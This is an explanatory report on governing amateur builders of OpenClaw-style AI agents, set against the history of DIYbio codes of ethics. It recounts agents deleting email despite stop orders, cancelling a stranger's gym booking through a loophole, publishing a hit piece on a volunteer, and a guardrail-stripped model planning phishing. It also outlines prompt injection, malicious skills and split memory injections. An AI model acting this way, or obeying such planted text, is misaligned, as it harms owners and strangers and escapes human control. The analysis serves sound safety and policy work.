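# Governing amateur builders of autonomous AI agents: what community biology can teach

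## Who are the amateur builders of AI agents, and what is community biology?

An autonomous AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running commands or sending email, without a person approving each one. At first, mostly software developers and companies worked with such programs. In the winter of 2025–26, free software let anyone with a spare computer and a few evenings set one up, and an amateur scene grew around it almost at once. An amateur builder is a person who assembles, modifies or runs an agent without oversight from an employer or institution.

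Community biology, or DIYbio (from "do-it-yourself biology"), is biological experimentation outside universities, companies and government, by amateurs and by trained people in their own time. It is an older scene than amateur agent building, with a similar problem. Its members began to organise in 2008, and onlookers soon asked what might happen when people with powerful tools had no institution overseeing them. Biologists and officials have had well over a decade to try out answers, compared with about a year for agent builders.

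### How a home-built agent works

The best-known software for the purpose is OpenClaw. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (IMDA, 2026), a case study from Singapore's regulator for media and information technology, describes it as an open-source personal assistant that people talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. OpenClaw is an agent framework, meaning software that connects a model to tools, memory and accounts. The model is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text, and cannot send an email on its own. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, the model becomes an agent when it runs in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step.

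In OpenClaw, a program called the Gateway keeps this loop going. Suppose the owner asks, by WhatsApp, for a cheaper car insurance quote. The Gateway sends the request to the model with notes from earlier conversations and a list of available tools. When the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) asked his installation for that list, it included tools for reading and editing files, running shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), searching the web and controlling a browser. The model returns the name of a tool, such as web search, and the input to give it. The Gateway runs the search and sends back the results, and the model picks the next step. The agent can continue until it has the quote, unless the owner has set a point at which it must stop and ask.

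Unlike a chatbot, which responds only when prompted, OpenClaw keeps running. *The Lobster in the Machine*, from the UN University Campus Computing Centre, explains that every 30 minutes by default, the agent reads a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md and acts if something on it needs doing. Its memory is a set of plain text files on the owner's disk. It starts with every permission of the user account that installed it, so it can open any file its owner can. IMDA warns that this includes the stored keys to the owner's other accounts.

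A skill is a downloadable file of instructions or code that gives an agent a new ability. In *After the Party*, a study of OpenClaw's public skill registry, ClawHub, Xiong and Zhang (2026) point out that a skill contains little or no program code and consists mainly of ordinary prose telling the agent how to do a task. What a skill can do therefore depends on the machine that loads it. Instructions for tidying a mailbox can have serious consequences if the agent has full access to a mail account, but they do nothing if it has no account. An owner can write a skill, download one, or describe the task and let the agent draft one. The agent can also search ClawHub and install skills itself. The registry held 33,399 listings on 20 March 2026 and 65,175 on 22 June.

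The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The owner opens an account, and the Gateway sends the company each request, along with any files or emails the task involves. This is a hosted model, and the company can limit the account, charge more for it or close it. The alternative is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run at home with free programs such as Ollama or LM Studio. After the download, the maker cannot see what the model is doing or switch it off. The chip maker NVIDIA offers a package named NemoClaw that installs OpenClaw and an open model with a single command. Various firms also rent out open-weight models by the request. They too can close an account, but the customer can take the same model to a competitor or run it at home. A plan to govern amateurs through the model companies would thus reach most of them today,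 but not those who run the model themselves.

### From hobby project to foundation

OpenClaw began as something its author wanted for himself. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, had already spent 13 years building a software company. The project's version history, which Willison searched for every change of name, starts on 24 November 2025 with "Warelay", a small tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. Steinberger renamed it Clawdis on 3 December, and by 19 December was describing it as a "Personal AI Assistant". It became Clawdbot on 4 January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January after a trademark complaint, and OpenClaw on 30 January. (Accounts in which the project starts life as Clawdbot, the UN University centre's among them, miss the first six weeks.)

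Fame came in the last days of January, as did Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit where only agents may post and people may only read. It opened on 28 January. According to the law firm Baker Botts (2026), an agent joins when its owner tells it to. It proves who owns it through a post on Twitter, downloads a Moltbook skill and starts writing. Within days 37,000 agents had registered and more than a million people had visited. The agents debated whether they were conscious, and one founded a religion. Willison thought most of it worthless, a replay of science fiction from the models' training text, and he suspected that some owners were telling their agents what to post. Readers had no way to tell whether an owner had directed a post, and the same problem arises whenever someone tries to hold an owner to account for what an agent did.

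In February Steinberger, who writes online as steipete, announced that he was joining OpenAI and that his "playground project" would move to a foundation. By the summer the OpenClaw Foundation was an American non-profit with full-time staff, and its donors included OpenAI and the University of Michigan. It reported 34 gatherings of enthusiasts in 16 countries within five months. OpenClaw 2.0, released at the end of August, added shared workspaces, role-based permissions and stronger barriers between the agent and the rest of the machine. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, saw these changes as a shift from individual enthusiasts towards companies.

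By then OpenClaw had many imitators. In February, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was already describing "Claws" as a class of software, and he mentioned one, NanoClaw, with a core of only about 4,000 lines of code. Hermes Agent appeared the same month. Interest in it grew in late April and May as new releases made it easier to use, according to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An amateur who dislikes one project's rules can therefore switch to another for free, or copy the code and remove the rules.

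### How many there are, and who counts as a builder

OpenClaw runs on its owners' machines and nobody keeps a register of them, so every count is indirect. The most specific figures, from April 2026, are more than 3 million monthly active users and more than 500,000 running copies in over 80 countries. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way of classifying agents, collected them from other sources. That is about six users per copy, which seems high for a personal assistant, although one owner quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) ran a single agent for a whole family. The number of copies is more credible than the number of users, because checks in late March found about 500,000 copies visible from the open internet. Such checks miss any copy hidden behind a home router.

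No figure as specific exists for late 2026, and the later evidence conflicts. Franzen reported that public interest had fallen substantially since peaking in March. Xiong and Zhang found that the creation of new skills had dropped by May to a fraction of its March level, though the registry was still growing in July. The foundation wrote that 4.5 million "new claws" were being born every week. It did not define the term, and half a year at that rate would come to more than 100 million, so the figure probably counts downloads, many of them automatic or repeated. Findstack's *AI Agent Adoption Statistics (2026)* recorded 394,000 stars for OpenClaw on the code-sharing site GitHub on 6 November, but noted that a star is a bookmark, not an installation. Any number for the end of the year is a guess, but between several hundred thousand and a few million people seems fair.

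Far fewer of them change the software. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, counted 933 contributors to version 2.0, of whom 569 were contributing for the first time. Some of the others work on OpenClaw for a living, at the foundation or at firms such as Red Hat and Tencent. More people must write skills, but one author can publish hundreds, so the size of the registry doesn't show how many people write them. Surveys of professionals don't help much either. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late-April poll of 1,100 developers and other workers, in which 17% or 19% had used OpenClaw (the text and the chart differ) and 6% had used Hermes, but the questions were about tools for work.

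The group has no sharp boundary. The foundation says that many of its users had never written a line of code. One person quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* failed three times to install OpenClaw and switched to a ready-made product. The amateurs are alike in that no one else has to approve their decision to run an agent. Reid and colleagues observe that a consumer who wants to run OpenClaw or Hermes decides alone, while an employee would need approval from a risk or compliance department.

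People who subscribe to a company's agent are in a different position from those who run their own, even when the products look much the same. Meta's Muse is an example. Begeek's *Meta ne le cache plus* (2026) reported that Nat Friedman, the head of product at Meta's AI laboratory, conceded that OpenClaw had strongly inspired Muse, though Meta says it wrote Muse from scratch. Meta can correct a fault for everyone who uses Muse within hours, while a fault in an agent run at home lasts until its owner installs the update. Regulators also know which company to contact about a problem with Muse.

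### Community biology

Community biologists trace their movement to 24 May 2008, when about 25 people met in the back room of a pub in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to ask whether molecular biology could be a hobby. The amateurs had professional biologists among them from this first meeting. *About DIYbio.org*, a history by the organisation that came out of the meeting, lists a dozen graduate students, several software engineers, a journalist, a few professors from Harvard and MIT, and a teenager who came with his father. Mac Cowell, who founded the organisation with Jason Bobe, opened by asking whether the group could become biology's Homebrew Computer Club, the Californian hobbyists' circle of the 1970s from which Apple emerged.

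Amateur biologists at first had nowhere to work. In April 2009 iGEM, a student competition in engineering organisms, barred amateur teams, citing liability and the lack of any safety framework for people outside institutional laboratories. The DIYbio organisers responded by setting up a safety working group. Kuiken's *The Global “DIYbio” Community* gives December 2010 as the date of the first American community labs, which are shared laboratories open to the public and usually run by volunteers. The movement was still tiny in 2011, when six American laboratories and delegates from five European countries met to write rules of conduct.

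Most projects in these places are modest. People in the pub talked about extracting DNA in the backyard and building a $10 PCR machine, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to study. Others took up fermentation. In a common beginners' class, students put a jellyfish gene into harmless bacteria to make the bacteria glow. A few people have gone much further. In 2020, the biohacker Josiah Zayner and, separately, a group called Radvac made their own experimental covid vaccines.

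Biologists sort such work by biosafety level, which sets the laboratory precautions according to the organism and what the experimenter does with it. Biosafety level 1 (BSL-1) is for organisms that do not normally make healthy people ill, such as baker's yeast or weakened laboratory strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. This work can be done on an open bench with gloves, hand-washing and a ban on eating. Level 2 (BSL-2) is for organisms of moderate risk, such as *Salmonella*, and adds trained staff, restricted entry and a ventilated cabinet for any step that might throw droplets into the air. Most community labs keep to level 1, and levels 3 and 4, which are for dangerous and often airborne diseases, are far beyond what a volunteer laboratory can handle.

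An amateur can use the biosafety scale to decide quickly how careful to be. For agents, *ASTELD* proposes a classification along six axes, and IMDA distinguishes personal experiments, use inside a company, and agents that deal with the public, with stronger safeguards as the stakes rise. Neither scheme is as well established as biosafety levels, which biologists have used for decades. An agent's risk also changes more easily than a yeast's, since its owner can increase the risk in a minute by connecting a bank account.

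### Four ways to govern amateurs

Norms are rules that a community sets for itself and enforces by approval, criticism or exclusion. The codes of ethics that DIYbio groups drafted in 2011 are the standard example. Among agent builders, norms so far amount to individual pleas. For example, after an OpenClaw agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, Willison asked other owners not to let their agents do the same.

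Shared infrastructure means facilities that many amateurs depend on. One example is a community lab, whose operators decide what comes in and can show newcomers how to handle it. ClawHub has a comparable role for agents, at least in theory.

Outreach is voluntary contact between authorities and amateurs, meant to inform both sides and encourage reporting. The FBI's friendly dealings with American biohackers are the best-known example.

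Licensing is a legal requirement to get permission before doing something. German law, for instance, allows genetic engineering only in laboratories that the authorities have registered or approved, so making the glowing bacteria from an American beginners' class in a German kitchen would be an offence. Supply control is similar, but suppliers decide who gets a risky material or service. Companies do this when they check orders for synthetic DNA or close a customer's account with an AI model.

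Norms, shared infrastructure and outreach take few resources and leave people free to experiment, but they only work on people who choose to take part. A licensing requirement also applies to people who would not volunteer, if somebody can find them, but it burdens every harmless hobbyist too. It lets the authorities learn who is doing the work, check the person or the premises before it starts, and stop it. Community biology in North America has managed largely without licences for amateurs. The question is whether codes of conduct, shared facilities and friendly officials served the same purposes there, and whether they could do so for people who run AI agents at home.

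## What harm have amateurs' agents done?

The publicly reported harm from amateurs' agents is mostly small: deleted email, hundreds of unwanted messages, a stranger's lost place on a gym waitlist, an insulting blog post. In choosing a remedy, the cause matters more than the size. Sometimes the agent does damage by mistake, sometimes an outsider hijacks it and uses its permissions against the owner, and sometimes the builder means harm from the start. Advice may help a careless owner, but someone who means harm will ignore it. It also matters who suffers, because strangers, unlike owners who lose their own files, never agreed to the risk. Damage to a shared resource, such as an open-source project or a skill registry, affects everybody who relies on it.

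### When the agent errs

Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, was running an OpenClaw agent on a Mac mini in February 2026. Goldman reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) that Yue had first tried it on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then gave it access to her real inbox. According to the posts that Willison reproduces, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and "don't action until I tell you to".

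The real inbox was much larger, and its size mattered because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. When a session outgrows the limit, the software condenses the earlier part into a summary, a step called compaction. According to Yue, her instruction disappeared during compaction, and the agent started deleting emails. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it was doing, then writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini.

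She called it a "rookie mistake". The ban on deleting was only a sentence in the conversation. IMDA recommends that owners enforce approval requirements in the surrounding software where they can, because an instruction to the model may be bypassed or "forgotten".

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, first used his OpenClaw agent to send a news digest to his inbox at 5:30 each morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). *Agents Unleashed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that other owners have had unexpectedly large bills. OpenClaw is free, but companies that host models may charge for all the text sent to and from them.

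Agents are more likely to make an error on longer tasks. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on single steps "becomes chaotic" over 20 of them. If each step fails independently of the others, the chance that all 20 go right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, and models have improved since February, so the true success rate may be far higher. But an agent can't undo some actions, such as sending 500 messages.

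An AI agent in Melbourne cancelled a stranger's gym reservation to move its user up a waitlist. The user, whom the Australian press calls Andrew, had asked his OpenClaw agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to book his morning classes. According to the magazine Information Age, the agent found a way around the booking limit and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. The gym's booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent cancelled another customer's. "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1," it reported, and Andrew moved from fourth place to third. He asked the agent to put the other customer back, but it could not.

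Accounts differ on what Andrew requested. Information Age reports that he asked whether the agent could move him up, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked it to do so. If he only asked whether it could, the agent acted without being told to. Either way, the customer who lost the place had no way to prevent the harm, but Andrew could have prevented it by requiring the agent to ask before acting, and the maker of the booking software could have prevented it with a routine check.

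Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), treated the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves a goal through a loophole that conflicts with what its user intended. It advised people to keep agents to low-risk tasks and to have a human approve actions that may affect others. However, ASD relied on a report by ABC News, which in turn relied on Andrew. Many readers doubted him because he works for a company that sells AI products.

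Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, called the incident "pretty fun" and told Information Age that the latest models from the top laboratories usually reject such behaviour. That is only partly reassuring, because the laboratories evidently lose control of agents too. In the same fortnight, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reported similar incidents in their own testing, and in Meta's case a model had hacked another company.

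### The attack on a volunteer

The best-documented case, which led Willison to plead with other owners, harmed a stranger and took up a shared project's time. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free and widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change that would make the library faster. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, partly to spare its volunteers, and because he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. The agent then published an essay of about 1,100 words accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice, and posted a link to it under his rejection.

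The agent's owner came forward anonymously some days later. Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* quotes part of the owner's statement, which calls the project a "social experiment". The owner had told the agent to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, submit the fixes and blog about the work, and to set its own reminders for all of this. When the agent reported that someone had commented on its code, the owner usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

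The set-up was careful in some respects. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) and had its own accounts, much as IMDA recommends. Those precautions protected the owner's private data but did not protect Shambaugh. The owner also switched among models from several companies, so that no company could see everything the agent was doing.

OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file named SOUL.md, and this owner published his agent's file. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes lines that call the agent a "scientific programming God" and tell it "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". Under "The Only Real Rule", the agent may do anything except be an asshole or leak private information. The file contains none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's training. The agent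 could also edit the file, as OpenClaw's default version of SOUL.md invites it to do. The owner could not say where some of the lines had come from and guessed that the agent had picked them up after joining Moltbook.

Willison thought it plausible that the agent had acted alone, but pointed out that an owner could easily have prompted the whole thing. The only evidence of the owner's role is the owner's anonymous statement. Before the owner came forward, Shambaugh argued in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it made little difference, since either way people can now produce targeted harassment with little effort and without leaving a trace. After reading the statement, he believed the attack was probably unplanned. The distinction matters a good deal to a regulator, even if it may matter little to the victim, because a careless owner might have followed a rule about reading posts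 before publication, and a malicious one would not.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its essay first. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to him that, it later admitted, an AI tool had fabricated. Shambaugh could reject the code, but he had no control over the essay. The agent's owner could have shut it down at any time but left it running for six more days.

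### When an outsider takes over

IMDA notes that OpenClaw, as a hobby project, did not undergo extensive security testing before its release. By late April 2026, the tracking service OpenCVE listed more than 400 vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw. More than 100 were rated "high" severity, meaning they could lead to serious damage such as data theft. More than 10 were rated "critical", which in practice means a stranger on the internet could easily take full control of the system without logging in.

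Popular open-source software attracts people who look for flaws, so some of that total probably reflects this extra scrutiny. The developers had also fixed many of the flaws by then and released over 100 updates, but the fixes help only owners who install them. Some owners had also left their servers exposed online. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of these OpenClaw servers, Krebs on Security (2026) reported. He warned that an intruder could filter an owner's incoming messages and change the agent's replies before the owner saw them.

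An attacker does not need a flaw in the software, however. An agent acts on text, and other people can supply the text.

The most direct attack is a malicious skill. The attacker uploads it to ClawHub under a useful-sounding name, and an owner, or the agent itself, installs it. The agent then treats the skill's text, including any harmful step, as guidance on how to do the job. If that step downloads malware, the malware runs with whatever access the owner gave the agent. The security firm Trend Micro found skills that posed as YouTube downloaders, cryptocurrency trackers and tools for Google's office software. They delivered Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals sensitive data from Apple users.

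IMDA cites scans by another firm, Koi Security, which found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. Part of that rise may come from more thorough scanning. Against the 33,399 listings that the registry held on 20 March, 824 is about one in forty, and the share in mid-February was probably higher, since the registry was still growing. Neither figure reveals how many people installed one. O'Reilly ran his own experiment with ClawHub and found such an attack easy to carry out. (Scanning the registry is among the remedies that a later section considers.)

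Prompt injection is text planted in a web page, email or file that an agent treats as an instruction. Suppose an attacker sends the owner an email containing an order to forward certain documents, and the owner asks the agent to summarise the day's mail. The Gateway passes the email to the model along with the owner's request. Because both arrive as text, the model may treat the attacker's order as part of its task and use the owner's permissions to forward the documents. This can happen without the owner installing anything, clicking a link or opening an attachment.

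Group chats create a similar vulnerability. Once an owner connects OpenClaw to a shared channel in a service such as Slack, the agent may accept instructions from anyone there. An attacker may not need to disguise the request. WIRED's *OpenClaw Agents Can Be Guilt-Tripped Into Self-Sabotage* describes a laboratory test in which Northeastern University researchers got an agent to hand over secrets by scolding it about information it had shared.

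If an injection plants text in the notes that OpenClaw keeps between sessions, the text survives a restart, so IMDA advises owners to rebuild a compromised system from a clean copy. The attacker can also split the injection into harmless-looking pieces. In IMDA's example, one planted note instructs the agent to gather all relevant data in one place whenever it prepares a financial report, and another instructs it to export any such collection to an external backup. When the owner eventually asks for a financial report, the agent follows both notes and sends the data to the attacker.

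The evidence for these methods is uneven. Investigators found data-stealing software inside malicious skills, so criminals have certainly used that method. IMDA's memory attack is only an illustration, and the Northeastern result comes from a laboratory.

Owners can also lose control through somebody else's negligence. Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, exposed millions of API keys soon after it opened, according to *Agents Unleashed*. An API key is a string of characters that a program uses like a password, so a thief who has one can pose as the program. The owners had only told their agents to join a popular site. They could replace their keys once they learned of the leak, but only Moltbook's operators could fix it. *Agents Unleashed* attributes the wider run of security problems to a combination of open-ended software, insecure design and inexperienced users, but experience would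 not have protected users from this leak.

### Builders who mean harm

A journalist's experiment shows that changing an agent's model can be enough to make it hostile. Will Knight of WIRED gave an OpenClaw agent access to his email, browser, chat accounts and credit cards for a week. According to ClawdBytes (2026), a site that summarises news about such agents, he set it to negotiate with the telephone company AT&T, and it began with standard bargaining tactics. Knight then replaced its model with a version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss 120B from which someone had removed the guardrails (the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests). Instead of haggling with AT&T, the agent planned to trick Knight into handing over his phone by sending him phishing (fraudulent) emails. He closed the chat and went back to the original model.

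Knight was looking for bad behaviour and was present to stop it, although people sometimes tell this as a story about an assistant that turned on its owner. The case is useful because only the model changed, while the framework, the permissions and the task stayed the same. Because the model had been downloaded, its maker could not have intervened. A single trial cannot show how often such a model would behave this way, but a builder who wanted a phishing agent could ask for one rather than rely on chance.

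Such a builder could also reach far more people than a careless owner does. Shambaugh warned that one person with a hundred agents, all gathering personal details and posting defamatory pieces, could affect thousands. Criminals have already posted malicious skills on ClawHub, though the victims there are the owners of OpenClaw agents.

Holding hobbyists responsible for crimes that other people commit with agents would be a mistake. Someone who uses an agent to steal is already breaking the law and has strong reason to hide. However, a lone criminal running an agent from a bedroom also fits the definition of an amateur builder, and hobbyists can help criminals without knowing it. A thief could take a key from a badly protected home agent and use it to run his own agent at the owner's expense. Better security habits among hobbyists would therefore protect other people as well as themselves.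 The relevant measures against criminals are policing, stronger defences and perhaps control over who can obtain the models.

### Why there is no incident rate

Nobody knows how often amateurs' agents do harm, because nobody reliably counts either the agents or the incidents. Five publicised cases among the roughly 500,000 copies of OpenClaw visible online in March would come to one in 100,000, but the true rate could be a hundred times higher without anyone knowing. Reid and colleagues note that researchers often do not agree on how to characterise a single agent's failures, let alone how to estimate their frequency.

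The known cases are also an unusual sample. Yue's post about her inbox drew close to 10 million views (Fortune, 2026), in large part because she was an AI safety director who had lost control of an AI. Knight writes for a technology magazine, and Shambaugh could describe what had happened to him on his own blog. If an agent deletes the email of somebody with no audience, few people will probably hear about it. On the other hand, a funny or alarming story can spread widely before anyone has checked it.

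Public incident databases draw largely on the same posts and news reports, but they do not always agree. Goldman wrote that Yue's agent deleted her entire inbox. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete them. That entry dates from 18 June, almost four months after the event.

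Near misses leave even less evidence. An owner who catches an agent just before it empties a folder has no obvious place to report it and little reason to try. IMDA points out that OpenClaw, by default, keeps its logs in a temporary directory that the computer clears at every restart. An owner who panics and reboots may erase the best record of what the agent did.

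## Did the DIYbio codes of ethics change behaviour?

Nobody has shown that the 2011 codes of ethics changed how amateur biologists did their experiments. The codes were voluntary, very short and vague about safety. When they were written, there was also little conduct to govern, since the first American community labs were, by Kuiken's dating, only months old. The codes may still have had indirect effects, because writing them brought organisers together and later gave some of them grounds for turning people away.

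### Two one-day meetings

DIYbio.org ran the project with the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a policy institute in Washington, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for it. DIYbio's co-founder Jason Bobe argued in Bionity's announcement of the partnership, *Responsible science for do-it-yourself biologists*, that the community was better placed than any other organisation to "set the pattern" for good practice worldwide. It made sense to try early because in 2011 the leaders of most groups were few enough to meet around one table, and whatever they agreed could reach newcomers before those newcomers formed their own habits.

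Concern for reputation also motivated the codes. According to the Wilson Center's *Community Ethics for DIYBio's Survival*, the press portrayed amateurs as lone wolves in basements, and the movement wanted to prove that it had ethical oversight. A code can reassure outsiders without changing anyone's conduct.

The European congress met in May 2011 at the London School of Economics, with participants from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland. According to the organisers' account, *Codes*, people from six groups in California, Texas, Massachusetts and New York met in San Francisco in July. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *DIYbio Continental Congress 2011* (2011) contains the call for delegates. Each active group could nominate one or two people, and the organisers capped each meeting at about 10 to 12. They planned two and a half hours of drafting workshops and an hour and a half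 of discussion of the results, and promised to post the proceedings online for comment.

Some members objected that a private meeting could not represent a community that existed mostly online, in an informal network that its organisers put at more than 2,000 people. An attendee at an event with the FBI in July 2011, whose notes are on the website diyhpl.us (2011), did not object to labs writing mandatory rules for their own premises. But the attendee warned that DIYbio.org would split if a few people meeting in private tried to impose a code on everyone. Another participant thought the exercise would mislead law enforcement, because DIYbio was really just an internet group.

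The complaint came up again two years later, in a DIYbio mailing list thread titled *Report on Governing Amateur Biology and Codes of Ethics* (Bobe, 2013). Bobe welcomed a study that had recognised the codes, and Bryan Bishop, another member, asked how "delegates" could represent unaffiliated individuals. Bobe conceded that "delegation" was a loaded word and that "participants" would be better. The objection matters because a person who never agreed to a code, and belongs to no group that did, has little reason to follow it, and the lone wolf of the newspaper stories was such a person.

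### The two texts compared

According to Erikainen (2022), in *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio*, the organisers intended to write a single global code but ended up with two. The *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from North American Congress* (2011) has seven items and the *Draft DIYbio Code of Ethics from European Congress* (2011) has ten. They share five subjects.

| Item | North American code | European code |
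|---|---|---|
| Open access | Promote citizen science and decentralised access to biotechnology (listed first) | Same wording (listed third) |
| Transparency | Share ideas, knowledge and data | Share ideas, knowledge, data and results (listed first) |
| Education | Engage the public about biology and its possibilities | Help educate the public about biotechnology's benefits and implications |
| Safety | "Adopt safe practices" | "Adopt safe practices" |
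| Peaceful purposes | Biotechnology "should" serve only peaceful purposes | Biotechnology "must" serve only peaceful purposes |
| Environment | Respect it | – |
| Tinkering | Tinkering leads to insight, and insight to innovation | – |
| Modesty | – | Know that you don't know everything |
| Community | – | Listen carefully to concerns and respond honestly |
| Respect | – | Respect humans and all living systems |
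| Responsibility | – | Recognise the complexity of living systems and your responsibility towards them |
| Accountability | – | Remain accountable for your actions and for upholding the code |

Both groups adopted the same three-word provision on safety, "Adopt safe practices." Neither code names an organism, a biosafety level, a procedure or a person to ask for advice. Newcomers who wanted to comply had to find out elsewhere which practices were safe, and reckless experimenters could claim to be complying. The notes from July 2011 list "group-level biosafety officers" among the principles under discussion, but the published code omits them. That principle would have been the easiest to check, because it only requires finding out whether a lab has a safety officer.

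The European additions mostly concern doubt about one's own knowledge and duties towards other people. Accountability comes closest to a means of enforcement, but the code does not specify who would hear a complaint or what would happen after one. Erikainen links the contrast to American individualism and to European research policy, which at the time stressed responsibility and openness to the public. That may be right, but with about a dozen people at each meeting, chance could also explain much of the difference.

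Neither text has been formally revised since 2011, according to DIYbio's *Code of Ethics* page, and both still have "draft" in their titles. The organisation that would have revised them was largely inactive by 2018.

### From principles to a manual

Amateur biologists wrote their next important text, *Community Ethics*, in October 2019 at the Global Community Bio Summit, a yearly meeting that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It has 12 principles, each followed by questions. Participants had suggested values too varied to combine into rules, so a small group of volunteers turned them into questions. Under "Safety", the old instruction became "How do we embrace safe practices within unconventional contexts?" Under "Accountability", one question is "How will we hold each other accountable?"

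Some of the questions in the 2019 document reflect eight years of experience. The 2011 codes presented openness as simply good, while the 2019 questions also cover its risks, which a lab could usefully discuss. But the questions don't prohibit anything, so a member who behaves badly hasn't broken a specific rule.

The *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook*, a manual of about 260 pages, followed a year later with detailed instructions. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (Mehlman, Conlon and Pearlman, 2023) describes its contents. The handbook advises every lab to appoint someone to screen projects, with a committee to help, and to find outside experts for difficult cases. It includes advice for home and garage labs. It also says that when a desperate patient writes to a community lab to ask for a treatment, the lab can ignore the message, decline with compassion or refer the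 person to professionals.

However, the handbook leaves a large gap by making no specific safety recommendations for newer gene-editing methods such as CRISPR, which lets an experimenter change DNA at a chosen point. Its authors explained that the safety requirements were still unclear and that regulators had published no guidelines for them to adapt. Genspace's *Community Biology Biosafety Handbook Portal*, where the New York lab hosts the text, labels it a beta draft and invites comments. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, paid for the work. The handbook appeared in October 2020, so it cannot explain how amateurs behaved in the decade before.

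### Criticism and exclusion

A member who ignored the codes risked criticism, mostly on social media, and exclusion. Exclusion works only where somebody controls who can join. Genspace could turn people away, and had already rejected a number of them, according to the notes from July 2011. But an interviewee in *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science* (Wexler, Choi and colleagues, 2023) said that the wider movement's members are those who "self-identify" as belonging, so nobody can keep them out.

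Wexler and colleagues studied Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform where amateurs and professionals worked together on covid projects. Its chat forum had nearly 2,000 registered users by late March 2020. JOGL's leaders disagreed about whether they needed a code of conduct, and one argued that they did, "to be allowed as an organization to exclude people". They adopted one, and every new member had to tick a box accepting it. But the code covered harassment, violence and trolling, not unsafe experiments. A separate biosafety board wrote guidelines on unsafe experiments, but these remained advisory. Some board members doubted that they had the authority to give orders, and some worried about liability if a project they had approved hurt someone.

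In late 2020 Radvac, the group with the homemade covid vaccine, explored joining the JOGL platform. JOGL's guidelines ruled out testing on humans without prior approval, and Radvac had published instructions for people to make and take the vaccine themselves. By then the biosafety board was no longer active. JOGL's leaders and two board members held an informal video call with Radvac, whose members then went quiet on the platform. One interviewee recalled that JOGL "shut down" the group, while another said JOGL had declined to work with Radvac but had not kicked it out. Two interviewees believed that written limits made it possible to refuse. A third, who was on the call, did not mention the guidelines as a reason.

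JOGL's refusal of Radvac's recipe is the best example of a written norm affecting a decision, though the norm came from JOGL's guidelines and not from the 2011 codes. The refusal probably protected JOGL's reputation more than anybody's health, because the recipe stayed on Radvac's website.

### The self-injections

The best-known challenges to the movement's norms came from people who experimented on themselves in public. In October 2017 Josiah Zayner, whose company sells gene-editing kits, injected himself with CRISPR material during a livestream. He did this at a biotechnology conference in San Francisco, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. He hoped to grow muscle by disabling the gene for myostatin, a protein that limits muscle growth, but the attempt failed.

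Neither code contains a rule against self-injection. Zayner could have cited the American one in his defence, since he was tinkering openly and promoting wider access to biotechnology. The movement did not reject him at once, either. On the DIYbio mailing list, the organisation's other co-founder asked what members thought of Zayner's wording but took no side himself (Cowell, 2017, *"DIY Human CRISPR" by Josiah Zayner*). Bishop replied that it was shameful that Zayner had only a small room and had to bring his own recording equipment, and offered to help him find funding. Individual labs could be much stricter. BioCurious in California, for instance, bans injecting any substance on its premises.

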